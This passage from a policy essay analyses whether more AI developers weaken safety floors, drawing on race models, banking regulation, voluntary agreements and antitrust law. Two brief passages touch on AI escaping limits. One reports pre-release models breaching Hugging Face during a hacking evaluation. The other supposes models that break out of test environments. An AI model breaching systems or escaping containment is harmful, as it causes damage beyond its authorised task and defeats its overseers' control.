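More competitors widen the middle zone by raising its upper boundary. With *N* developers in each race, that boundary is 1 − 1/(*N·H·v*), where *H* = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*. At *v* = 1.5 it is 88% for three developers, 94% for five and 97% for eight. Regulation becomes necessary in more situations because a larger group is more likely to include a developer that cuts corners and wins. The lower boundary doesn't move, so regulation is still unnecessary below it, where the group is better off taking the risk.

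Han (2022) reports in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* that punishing every unsafe developer reduces unsafe behaviour in the middle zone, as intended, but also in the low-risk zone, where it was beneficial. Han prefers letting developers choose whether to make a binding safety pledge and punishing only those who break it. In the simulations, this reduces unsafe behaviour in the middle zone without over-regulating the low-risk zone. However, because developers can decline to pledge, the scheme is not a floor.

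A regulator needs to know which zone the industry is in to judge whether a floor would help. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, acknowledges that the data needed to estimate the risk and the gain from speed are usually missing early in a technology's development, when the regulator has to decide.

The warning about over-regulation is weaker for catastrophic risks than it looks, because "social welfare" in these models is the average payoff of the developers. Han and colleagues consider setbacks that also hurt other participants in the race, but not harm to the public. If a setback did outsiders ten times as much harm as the prize is worth, the same arithmetic would lower the highest risk worth taking at *v* = 1.5 from 33% to 3%. The low-risk zone still exists, and ordinary AI products may well belong in it, but for the most dangerous systems it could be very small.

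The short race also shows how a floor can fail to bind in practice. In the model, an unsafe developer has some probability of being caught and losing its income for that round. This probability appears in neither boundary, because a round's income is trivial compared with the prize. The boundaries don't change even if the developer also loses its income from later rounds. A penalty that lets the winner keep the prize does not deter a developer that expects the prize to be enormous. Detection matters more in a long race, where everyday income outweighs a distant prize. Han and colleagues find that developers in a long race may even be more careful than is best for the group.

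A uniform floor may also be unnecessary if firms differ greatly in influence. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) placed the same game on networks in which a few developers have many connections and most have few. Unsafe behaviour became less common in almost all conditions, whereas almost nothing changed on a regular grid, where everyone has the same number of neighbours. The researchers suggest intervening with a few well-connected participants could change behaviour across the whole population. That is an argument for applying the floor only to frontier developers, provided smaller firms copy them.

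### Capital requirements for banks

Bank regulation is a close parallel, because economists have asked whether a legal minimum can offset more intense competition between banks. The minimum is a capital requirement, which makes a bank's owners fund part of its lending with their own money. Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, model a bank that can make prudent loans or gamble. The gamble pays more if it succeeds but less on average, and if it fails, depositors or their insurer bear much of the loss.

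A bank that fails also loses its licence and all its future profits, which economists call its franchise value. The bank stays prudent as long as the extra profit from gambling today is smaller than the franchise value it can expect to lose. Competition for deposits raises the interest banks pay, which shrinks their future profits, and with enough competition every bank gambles.

A capital requirement has two opposite effects. Owners with more of their own money at stake lose more if a gamble fails, which encourages prudence. But capital is expensive, so the requirement also lowers future profits and gives owners less reason to protect the bank. For banks that care enough about the future, the second effect is stronger, and at a given deposit rate more capital makes gambling more attractive. Hellmann and colleagues conclude that a requirement can still restore prudence, but only at an inefficiently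 high level. Regulators could get the same result with less capital if they also capped the interest banks pay on deposits, which would limit competition between banks.

*Capital Requirements, Market Power and Risk-Taking in Banking* (Repullo, 2002) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. In its model, franchise value is inversely proportional to the square of the number of banks, so going from three banks to eight cuts it by 86%. A capital requirement does not reduce it further, because banks pass the whole cost on to depositors by paying them less interest. Only the encouraging effect remains, and a high enough requirement always makes prudent lending stable. Repullo's formulas also imply that the capital needed levels off as the number of banks grows, so one sufficiently high requirement would work for any number of banks. This matches the result for the race in which nobody knows who is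 ahead.

The two models differ on who pays for the floor. If AI developers can pass the cost of testing on to customers, they keep their future profits, which give them one reason to avoid a disaster. If developers have to absorb the cost, a demanding floor could partly undermine itself by reducing those profits, especially in a crowded market where they are already thin. In both models, a high enough requirement can offset competition. It may have to be very high, and Hellmann and colleagues note that countries with different degrees of competition would need different requirements.

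### What the models take for granted

All of these results depend on a regulator who can measure what the law requires. Hellmann and colleagues assume that the regulator cannot see how risky a bank's loans are, but a capital requirement still works because an inspector can count capital and the requirement changes the owners' incentives. The race has no such substitute for measuring risk directly. To enforce a floor of 0.6, someone must be able to tell a system with a 40% chance of disaster from one with a 50% chance before either is released. The results also assume that the floor covers everything that affects safety and applies to every team, including those abroad.

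The regulator must also set the floor at the right level and adjust it as conditions change. If the gains from cutting corners grow as AI becomes more valuable, a floor that was high enough one year may be too low the next.

Perfect compliance is probably the least realistic assumption. *Minimum quality standard regulation*, an article in the *Journal of Regulatory Economics*, notes that earlier models of minimum standards all rely on it, but cites findings that about 20% of child care centres broke rules such as limits on group size, often by a wide margin, and that 27% of nursing homes in California failed to meet minimum staffing levels.

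The temptation to cheat in the race grows with the number of teams. One example is the case in which no capabilities are known, the law sets a safety floor of 0.6, and one team can secretly ignore it while the others obey.

| Teams | Safety the cheat would choose | Its chance of winning | Rise in its payoff | Overall risk (0.40 if all comply) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 54% | under 1% | 0.42 |
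| 5 | 0.40 | 40% | 33% | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 35% | 104% | 0.49 |

A team that violates the floor gains little when two teams compete, but more than doubles its payoff when ten do. Although the floor holds safety constant as firms enter, the incentive to violate it keeps growing. A regulator overseeing eight developers therefore needs stronger enforcement than one overseeing three to achieve the same level of safety.

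## Where competition moves when a floor binds

A firm does not have to break a rule to escape its effect, because it can cut the precautions that the law leaves alone.

The Armstrong race shows how far competition can move when a floor binds. In one version, no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, and *μ* = *e* = 1. Suppose safety in this version is the average of a testing score and a security score, and the law sets a floor of 0.8 for testing only.

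- Without the law, two teams choose an overall safety of 0.5, say 0.5 on each precaution. With it, they raise testing to 0.8 and cut security to 0.2. Overall safety is still 0.5, because only the overall level affects a team's chances of winning or causing a disaster.
- Eight teams would have chosen 0.125. They raise testing to 0.8 and drop security altogether, which gives 0.4.

The partial floor therefore works like a uniform floor of 0.4. It helps in the crowded race, but much less than one would expect from the test scores. The example also assumes that one precaution can fully replace the other. If thieves can steal a well-tested model and strip out its safeguards, levels of 0.8 and 0.2 are probably worse than 0.5 and 0.5.

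### Shifting the work to another firm

Safety work can also move between firms. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it, for instance for hospitals or law firms. The game has four steps:

1. The regulator announces a floor for the developer, the specialist or both.
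2. The developer brings the system to safety level *β*₀.
3. The specialist raises it to *β*₁, or walks away, in which case neither firm earns anything.
4. The firms share the revenue, which grows with the safety of the final product.

In the simplest version, the payoffs are

developer: *δβ*₁ − *β*₀²

specialist: (1 − *δ*)*β*₁ − (*β*₁ − *β*₀)²

where *δ* is the developer's share of the revenue. Safety has no upper limit here, and each extra unit costs more than the last.

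Suppose the firms split the revenue equally. Without a rule, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever level of safety the developer has reached, because any further work would cost more than it brings in. The developer also contributes 0.25, so the final product has a safety level of 0.5.

Now suppose the law requires the specialist to reach 0.49, which is less than the market already delivers. The developer can then stop doing any safety work, because the specialist has to reach 0.49 to sell anything and can still make a tiny profit by doing so. The developer keeps half of the revenue and pays nothing. The final product is slightly less safe than it was without a rule, which Laufer and colleagues call backfiring.

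The table applies their formulas to several floors, again with an equal split.

| Floor | Developer's safety work | Specialist's safety work | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Specialist 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Specialist 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
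| Developer 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Developer 0.50, specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A safety floor on the specialist reduces safety if it is set between 0.375 and 0.5, by up to a quarter of what the market would have delivered. If the floor is below 0.375, the developer earns more by carrying on as before. A high floor on the specialist raises safety, but the developer takes all of the specialist's profit. A floor on the developer alone never reduces safety.

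With floors on both firms, safety doubles and both earn more than they would without a rule. The firms could not achieve this through an agreement alone. If the developer did 0.5 units of safety work because the specialist promised to add the same, the specialist would earn more by adding only 0.25 units (0.31 instead of 0.25). The developer would then earn 0.13, less than it earns with no deal, so it would not do the extra work. The law makes the specialist's promise credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some firms openly ask for regulation.

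A larger example in the paper has one developer, three specialists and a second attribute, performance. A floor of 1.2 on the specialists alone lowers safety in two of the three domains and reduces total safety. (In the June 2025 revision, the same kind of floor lowers safety in all three.) Adding a floor of 0.8 for the developer removes these losses and improves the least safe product without reducing performance.

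Letting the firms renegotiate their shares does not solve the problem. With a specialist floor of 0.49, the split that maximizes their joint payoff gives the developer 88% of the revenue. Each firm then does half of the safety work, the specialist only breaks even, and safety is still 0.49.

A floor can backfire only if the firms would have done some safety work without it. In this model they do, because safer products bring in more revenue. That is plausible for risks like a medical chatbot giving wrong doses. It is much less plausible for catastrophic risks, so a weak specialist floor would displace little voluntary work on them.

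The model also has only one developer, and Laufer and colleagues leave competition among several developers to later research. A specialist that could choose among eight developers would presumably prefer a system already close to the legal minimum. That preference might limit how much work a developer could push onto its customers.

### Quality floors and waiting periods

A floor can also change when firms act. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preliminary paper, models two firms that each choose when to release an AI model. The model gets better the longer a firm works on it, and a better model does less harm. A firm that releases at time *t* earns

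*e*^(−*rt*) · *v*(*q*(*t*)) · (its market share),

where *q* is quality, *v* is what buyers will pay for that quality, and *r* is the rate at which the firm discounts later income. The firm that releases first gets more than half of the market.

Both firms would like more time, but neither wants to be second. They release at the earliest moment when going first is as profitable as letting the rival go first and then taking as long as they like. In Qi's numerical example, the first firm to release gets 70% of the market and quality runs from 0 to 1. A single firm would release at a quality of 0.91, while two rivals release at 0.32. The best quality for society, counting the harm, is 0.93.

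More rivals make this worse because each firm that comes later gets a smaller share. Qi's formulas imply that firms release models at a quality of 0.16 when there are three firms and 0.04 when there are eight. But if the law requires 0.93, every firm releases as soon as it reaches that level, since none would gain by waiting longer. The flattening is then complete, because models are equally good whether three firms compete or eight.

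Qi argues that a mandatory waiting period would lead firms to release worse models on the same dates as before. Under such a rule, a firm must announce that its model is ready and then wait for a fixed time before releasing it. Development stops at the announcement, much as a drug company cannot reformulate a medicine while the regulator reviews it. Qi concludes that firms would announce earlier by the length of the wait, leaving them less time to improve the model.

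That conclusion does not follow from Qi's equations. The wait delays income equally for the firm that announces first and the firm that follows, which multiplies both payoffs by the same factor. The two payoffs are therefore still equal at the same moment, so firms stop work when they would have stopped without the wait and release the same model later. The table shows the difference for a wait of 0.2 time units.

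| Rule | Development stops | Release | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Waiting period, as Qi describes it | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Waiting period, from Qi's equations | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Quality floor of 0.93 | 2.64 | 2.64 | 0.93 |

A waiting period could still make a firm rush if the firm had to beat a date that the wait does not move, such as the release of an exempt rival. If that rival will release at 0.38, a firm bound by the wait would have to stop work by 0.18 to be first. With 70% of the market at stake, it would do better to come second with a good model, but with 90% at stake it would rush.

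Qi acknowledges that the result depends on firms stopping development when they announce a model, and expects better models if firms can keep working during the wait. Even that is doubtful, because a firm that can keep working has a reason to announce before its model is ready, use the wait to finish it, and release it on the original date. The wait would then improve quality only if it were longer than the time firms would have spent on development anyway. A regulator could refuse to accept unfinished models, but it would need a quality test to recognize them.

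The case for a quality floor is stronger than the case against waiting periods, though it also relies on simplifications. In Qi's model, quality and safety are the same thing, but a more capable AI system can be more dangerous. Quality in the model also depends only on time, so firms cannot reach the required level sooner by buying more chips or skipping steps. Real developers can, and a quality floor would give them a reason to race to it. Qi adds that a standard nobody can define precisely may work as a delay in practice.

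### Rules that start at release

Many proposed floors apply when a developer releases a model to the public. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, trace this to the regulation of ordinary products, where development comes before use and the danger comes from customers using the product. A developer can also use an unreleased model inside the company, which Kwon and Casper call internal deployment. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would be enforced only for models released outside the company.

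A strict release test leaves at least three things open to competition, one of which is the internal use of models. A model that has not passed the test can still write code, run experiments and help build its successor. Kwon and Casper note that companies often give internal systems fewer safeguards than public ones and more access, such as permission to change experimental code or start training runs. The developer can then use the model's work to get ahead in the next round of competition.

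Firms can also compete on the speed of training. The labs in Gan's model race by choosing how much computing power to devote to capability, and a release test does not limit that choice. If every developer must pass the same test, the first to have a model ready for it still gains an advantage.

Developers can also choose when to test. Internal systems have no release dates or fixed versions, and staff may retrain them or connect them to other systems at any time. A test result describes the system only as it was on the day of the test. A developer could test an early version and then keep changing it, or delay testing until a serious problem would be very expensive to fix.

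Developers use models internally before release. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, according to *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025). *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that by late 2026 both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

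Harm can also happen before release. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, its pre-release models caused a security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident happened while OpenAI was testing the models' hacking abilities, so a rule that only required such tests before release would not have prevented it.

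The reports show that a developer can gain a great deal from a model it never sells. They do not show that a safety floor caused the companies to keep these models internal. By Mills's account, the companies had struggled to make them safe enough to release. A strict release test would make internal use relatively more attractive, because it would delay the income from sales but not the benefits to research. Those benefits could make a long test easier to tolerate, and so reduce the temptation to rush it, but the race to build the next model would continue during the test.

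### Where to attach a floor

Legislators have to choose the stage at which a floor applies, the firms it covers and the event that triggers it. The right stage depends on when the harm could arise. A test before release may be enough for a tool that is dangerous only when customers use it, but a model that could break out of a test environment or help build a more dangerous successor needs a floor that applies before internal use begins.

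The developer needs its own safety floor if it could otherwise leave the safety work to its customers. Specialists also need one if their changes can make a safe model dangerous, or if the developer will invest in safety only when it can rely on them to do their share.

A measured level of capability is a better trigger than an announcement or a release, because a developer can choose the date of either. But a capability trigger gives developers a reason to avoid measuring, so the law would also have to require regular tests during training. Current laws in California and New York explicitly address developers' internal use of their models, while Pistillo calls the EU AI Act's coverage of such use an open question.

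Earlier triggers are also harder to enforce. Users, researchers and competitors can see a public release, but regulators cannot find out for themselves which internal systems exist or what they can do. If the law exempts research, as the EU's does for systems built solely for scientific research and development, someone has to decide when an experiment has become everyday use. Kwon and Casper point to nuclear power, where inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data. A floor on internal AI use would probably need similar inspections at every frontier developer, so a policy that raised the number of developers from three to eight would need more than twice as many inspectors.

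## Voluntary agreements among rivals and the case for law

Developers could try to hold each other to a safety standard without inspectors or a statute. Each firm would promise to take care as long as the others did, and the threat of a return to racing would deter them from breaking the promise. Economists worked out long ago when such promises hold, because price-fixing cartels depend on them too.

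### When restraint pays

Suppose *n* equal firms share a market worth 1 in every period. While they all comply with the agreement, each earns 1/*n*. A firm that cheats, for instance by skipping the agreed tests and releasing first, takes the whole market for one period. The agreement then collapses, and the cheating firm earns nothing afterwards.

Let *δ* be the weight a firm puts on the future, so that 1 in the next period is worth *δ* now. Complying for ever is worth (1/*n*)(1 + *δ* + *δ*² + …), which equals 1/(*n*(1 − *δ*)). Cheating is worth 1. Firms therefore comply when

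*δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

To sustain a voluntary agreement, two firms must each place a weight of at least 0.5 on the future, five firms at least 0.8, and ten firms at least 0.9. The minimum rises because each added firm shrinks the share that a cheating firm gives up, while the prize for cheating stays the same.

Agreements among competing firms are harder to sustain when there are more firms. Competition authorities welcome this when the agreement is about prices. But a policy that raises the number of AI developers from three to eight would make safety agreements harder to sustain as well as price-fixing.

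The calculation assumes that everyone notices cheating at once. AI developers may see that a rival has taken their customers without knowing whether it skipped its tests or simply built a better model. If a cheat keeps the whole market until the others catch it, and they catch it with probability *q* in each period, the condition becomes

*δ* ≥ (*n* − 1)/(*n* − 1 + *q*).

| Firms | Weight on the future needed if cheating is certain to come to light | If the chance is 50% per period | If the chance is 25% per period |
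|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The punishment is also unrealistically harsh. If firms that go back to racing still earn half what they earned under the agreement, three firms need a weight of 0.80 and eight need 0.93, even when everyone notices cheating at once.

Firms put less weight on the next period when periods are longer. Suppose developers discount income by 10% a year and see a 20% chance each year that one of them wins for good and the race ends. Their weight on the following year is then 0.8/1.1, or about 0.73. If it takes a year to notice cheating, an agreement holds among three firms but not four. If it takes only a month, the weight on the next period is about 0.97, and the agreement could hold among as many as 38 firms. Quick detection can therefore sustain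 an agreement among many competitors, at least when a firm that cheats cannot keep what it gained.

### A race with a shared disaster

Firms in a cartel lose only money when their agreement fails. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, add the risk of a disaster that would ruin everyone, and ask whether that risk can make profit-seeking firms slow down without government intervention.

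In their model, two firms each choose how fast to develop at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing the progress of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster can strike only while the more capable firm is above the threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. Before a disaster, a firm's profit rises at rate *α* with its own capability and falls at a smaller rate *β* with its rival's.

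Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In one, both firms always race. In the other, which they call pacing, a leader may wait for its rival to catch up, and the two then advance together at the speed of the safety threshold. A pattern is stable if neither firm would gain by departing from it. If the risk of disaster above the threshold is a constant *λ* per unit of time, the results are:

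- When *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), only racing is stable.
- When *λ* is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both stable.
- When *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, only pacing is stable.

A firm that paces gives up 1 − *g* of speed. If it slows down alone, it loses profit growth of (1 − *g*)*α*. If both firms slow down, each loses only (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), because the rival's slowdown makes up for part of the loss. In the middle range, the danger is therefore great enough to justify slowing down together but not alone, so neither firm will go first. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead earns slightly more by racing (0.3448 per unit of its initial profit) than by holding back until its rival, which never stops racing, has caught up (0.3396).

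Unlike in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, greater danger favours restraint here, because a leader that slows down lowers its own risk. Faster progress on safety and more patience also favour restraint. But if capabilities are already far above the threshold, the firms keep racing even under the pacing pattern, because they would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

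Hidden capabilities make restraint harder. Suppose each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed lag, when the rival releases its model. A firm that cheats can then race unseen during the lag, and it keeps its lead even if its rival starts racing in response. In the middle range of risk, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, the formulas give a longest tolerable lag of 0.61 time units when *λ* is 0.9, but only 0.09 when the danger is more moderate, with *λ* at 0.6. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms could shorten the lag.

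The model has only two firms, so it cannot show what happens when eight compete, or even whether more firms would make pacing easier or harder to sustain. If each newcomer's progress cut into the others' profits as much as the first rival's did, racing together would become less rewarding as firms entered, and pacing might be stable at lower levels of risk. But in the middle range, a firm will pace only if it expects its rivals to pace too. The model does not explain how firms come to expect this, and trusting seven rivals is harder than trusting one.

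### What AI companies have promised

In 2023, leading AI companies made a set of voluntary safety commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the companies on what they had publicly done since. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The top six scores, all at least 60%, went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

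A low score may mean that a company did little or that it published little, and a high score may reflect work the company would have done anyway. The commitments were often vague, and nobody set up a way to monitor them. A company that broke its word therefore ran little risk that its rivals would find out, which is like a very low *q* in the repeated game.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made promises that were stricter on paper. They agreed to define the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those levels. But each company sets its own levels, so a firm under pressure can keep its promise by raising them.

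Some companies' policies also cover what happens if a rival is less careful. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

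A clause like this could support restraint, because it serves as a warning to rivals that they will lose their advantage if they are careless. It also makes a company's safeguards depend on the behaviour of its least careful competitor. The more rivals there are, the more likely one of them is to trigger the clause.

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, quotes this explanation and concludes that competition left the company no choice. The explanation doesn't establish this, because it comes from the company that wanted to be free of its promise. Still, the episode is consistent with what the race models predict for a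 firm that restrains itself alone.

None of these promises is a fair test of the repeated game, because the companies made them individually or in parallel, with no shared way to detect a breach and no agreed response to one. The record shows that loose promises are unreliable, but it is much weaker evidence of how a monitored agreement among a few firms would work.

### The calls to pace the frontier

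In a July 2026 statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI development. The signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to Rep. Whitesides's office.

Huamani and Chan (2026) reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the heads of rival companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, all said in September that development needed to slow down. Their statements came after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity. Amodei proposed that leading developers agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from the government. He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind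 of access as employees, including offices, badges and company laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

Evaluators with that kind of access could shorten the lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model if they are allowed to tell other companies or the government what they see. But Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that such auditing is "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until companies settle the measures and make them public. A company that decides to cheat could also stop letting the evaluators in.

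The White House accord, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, followed at the end of September. It calls for internal controls, people with the authority to apply them, outside assessments and a board committee to review progress. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced way to enforce it. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reported that government and company leaders agreed on 3 December to set dates for four of the accord's goals. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and Stan reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. These dates make a broken promise easier to spot than it was in 2023, but a company that misses one still faces no penalty beyond embarrassment.

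The accord does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman came closer to proposing such a limit on 30 November, when they called for standards to keep people in control, as Hashim and colleagues note. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to define the limits.

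Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limiting perplexity would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Firms would then compete on whatever the agreement does not measure, as they do under a partial safety floor. Two firms that both want a limit have not yet agreed on what to measure, and any other firm that joined would have to accept the same measure.

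### The antitrust obstacle

Developers that want to slow down together also face a legal problem, because US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to produce less or sell later. Concern for public safety is a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. It argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, careless work and endanger the public, which is the same racing effect in a different trade. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, holding that courts may ask whether a restraint promotes or suppresses competition, but that only Congress may excuse one on the ground that competition itself is dangerous.

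The ruling does not rule out some kinds of cooperation. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists several, including joint testing, sharing incident reports, and an agreed pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI had already piloted joint testing by 2025. A pause carries much more legal risk. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* warns that even an agreement to limit the first release of a dangerous model could resemble a restraint on output. Courts can treat such restraints as illegal without weighing the reasons for them.

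Fear of antitrust law may deter firms from cooperation that is legal. Just Security quotes the director of the Frontier Model Forum, who testified that antitrust concerns had kept members from even discussing how to counter distillation, the training of a rival model on their own models' outputs. In late 2024 the government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and an official opinion on a particular plan often takes months.

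It is hard to tell how much restraint antitrust law has prevented, partly because a company that does not want to slow down has good reason to blame the law. The Just Security article, written by members of an institute that advised on a bill to change the law, calls fear of antitrust liability a central factor but accepts that commercial pressure and personal rivalries also matter. Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety.

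Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate in July 2026. The bill would exempt two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law. Firms could share information and assistance about listed security risks, and they could agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI to reduce those risks. The list covers theft or misuse by hostile states, help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control, dangerous self-improvement, and unauthorized access.

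The exemption for delays comes with conditions:

- The firms must notify the Justice Department in writing before they start, naming the risk and the scope of the restriction.
- Reducing the risk must be their exclusive purpose, with no more than an insubstantial part of the action serving any other.
- If someone sues, the firms have to prove their good faith and their purpose.
- The Attorney General can ask a court to stop a delay that is likely to increase the listed risks overall.

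The purpose test could be hard to pass because an opponent in court could usually point to a commercial motive. A delay gives lagging firms time to catch up and saves every firm the cost of hurrying. The secrecy of the notices would also limit public oversight, since customers and smaller rivals might never learn what the largest developers had agreed. The bill states that its protection for sharing information does not permit price-fixing or dividing up a market, but it includes no such statement for agreed delays, where the purpose test would be the only safeguard.

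PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* lists the bill as referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and PolicyRisk shows no roll-call votes on it. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations.

AI companies have also asked for a broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, but the Trump administration is hostile to it. The objection, reflected in Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, is that large firms would use an exemption to keep out competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, similarly objected that Amodei's plan would let a few powerful companies from one country set limits for everyone "behind an antitrust waiver".

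Even if the bill passed, it would only permit agreements. It would not require any firm to join one or penalize a firm that broke one. It could help firms detect cheating by letting them share more information, and firms might write penalties into a contract. Without better detection or contractual penalties, eight developers would be as tempted to cheat as before.

### What law adds

Thomas argues that law can remove this temptation because mandatory membership of a regulated body "directly neutralizes the race to the bottom". A law can punish cheating, force firms to reveal what they are doing, and bind firms that would rather stay out, all of which a voluntary agreement struggles to do.

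In the repeated game, a penalty can sustain an agreement that firms would otherwise break. Suppose firms put a weight of 0.6 on the next period. Two firms will keep an agreement unaided, but three will keep it only if the state fines a cheat at least 0.17 of the whole market's profit in one period, and eight firms need a fine of 0.69. A fine of 1 is enough for any number of firms, because it takes away everything a cheat could gain. As more firms enter, the weight on the future that a voluntary agreement requires keeps climbing towards 1, but the necessary fine levels off.

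If the state catches only a quarter of cheats, the fine has to be four times as large as it would be if every cheat were caught, and a firm may not have that much money. Thomas argues that developers will also discount the threat of lawsuits, because a catastrophe would bankrupt them anyway. A law meant to prevent disasters must therefore also let the state stop a release or suspend a model.

A legal requirement to provide information has less of an advantage over voluntary arrangements when firms are willing to give outsiders access, as Anthropic and OpenAI say they are. The requirement matters most for a firm that is unwilling, or becomes unwilling when it falls behind.

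Universal membership is probably the greatest advantage of a legal requirement. When most developers hold back, a firm outside the agreement benefits from their restraint and can take their customers. According to Just Security, the Frontier Model Forum does not include Musk's AI company or any startups. Thomas compares the Forum with FINRA, the industry-run body that regulates more than 3,000 US brokerage firms under federal supervision. Brokers cannot trade without joining FINRA. A voluntary agreement among 3,000 equal firms would require a weight on the future of 0.9997, so it is hard to imagine one lasting.

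FINRA shows that a law can bind a very large number of rivals to one set of rules, but Thomas offers no data on whether the number of competing brokers affects how well they behave. He concedes that a fraudster like Bernie Madoff can hide among thousands of brokers, and expects supervision to be easier with perhaps a dozen AI developers.

The case for law also assumes that a legislature will act. Passing a law takes a majority of legislators rather than the consent of every firm, and the law then stays in force until someone repeals it. But legislators must first form that majority, and Duball reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson described consensus as "elusive". Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest federal proposal, partly because it would let a government testing centre limit how fast capabilities grow. However, most of its measures would not take effect for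 18 months.

The companies' support for legislation is weaker evidence than it appears. A firm can call for a rule and keep racing until the rule applies, which gives up far less than slowing down first. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. Firms that expect to lose from a rule can also lobby against it, so a problem that prevents companies from reaching an agreement may also arise in Congress.

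Three developers that watch each other closely and expect to compete for years could plausibly keep a safety agreement without a mandatory floor, and might need only a narrow antitrust exemption. Eight developers would find it much harder. A government that plans to add developers should therefore have a binding floor in force before they arrive, because the original three's voluntary agreement may not survive while Congress debates a law to replace it.

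## Airlines after deregulation: more carriers under one safety code

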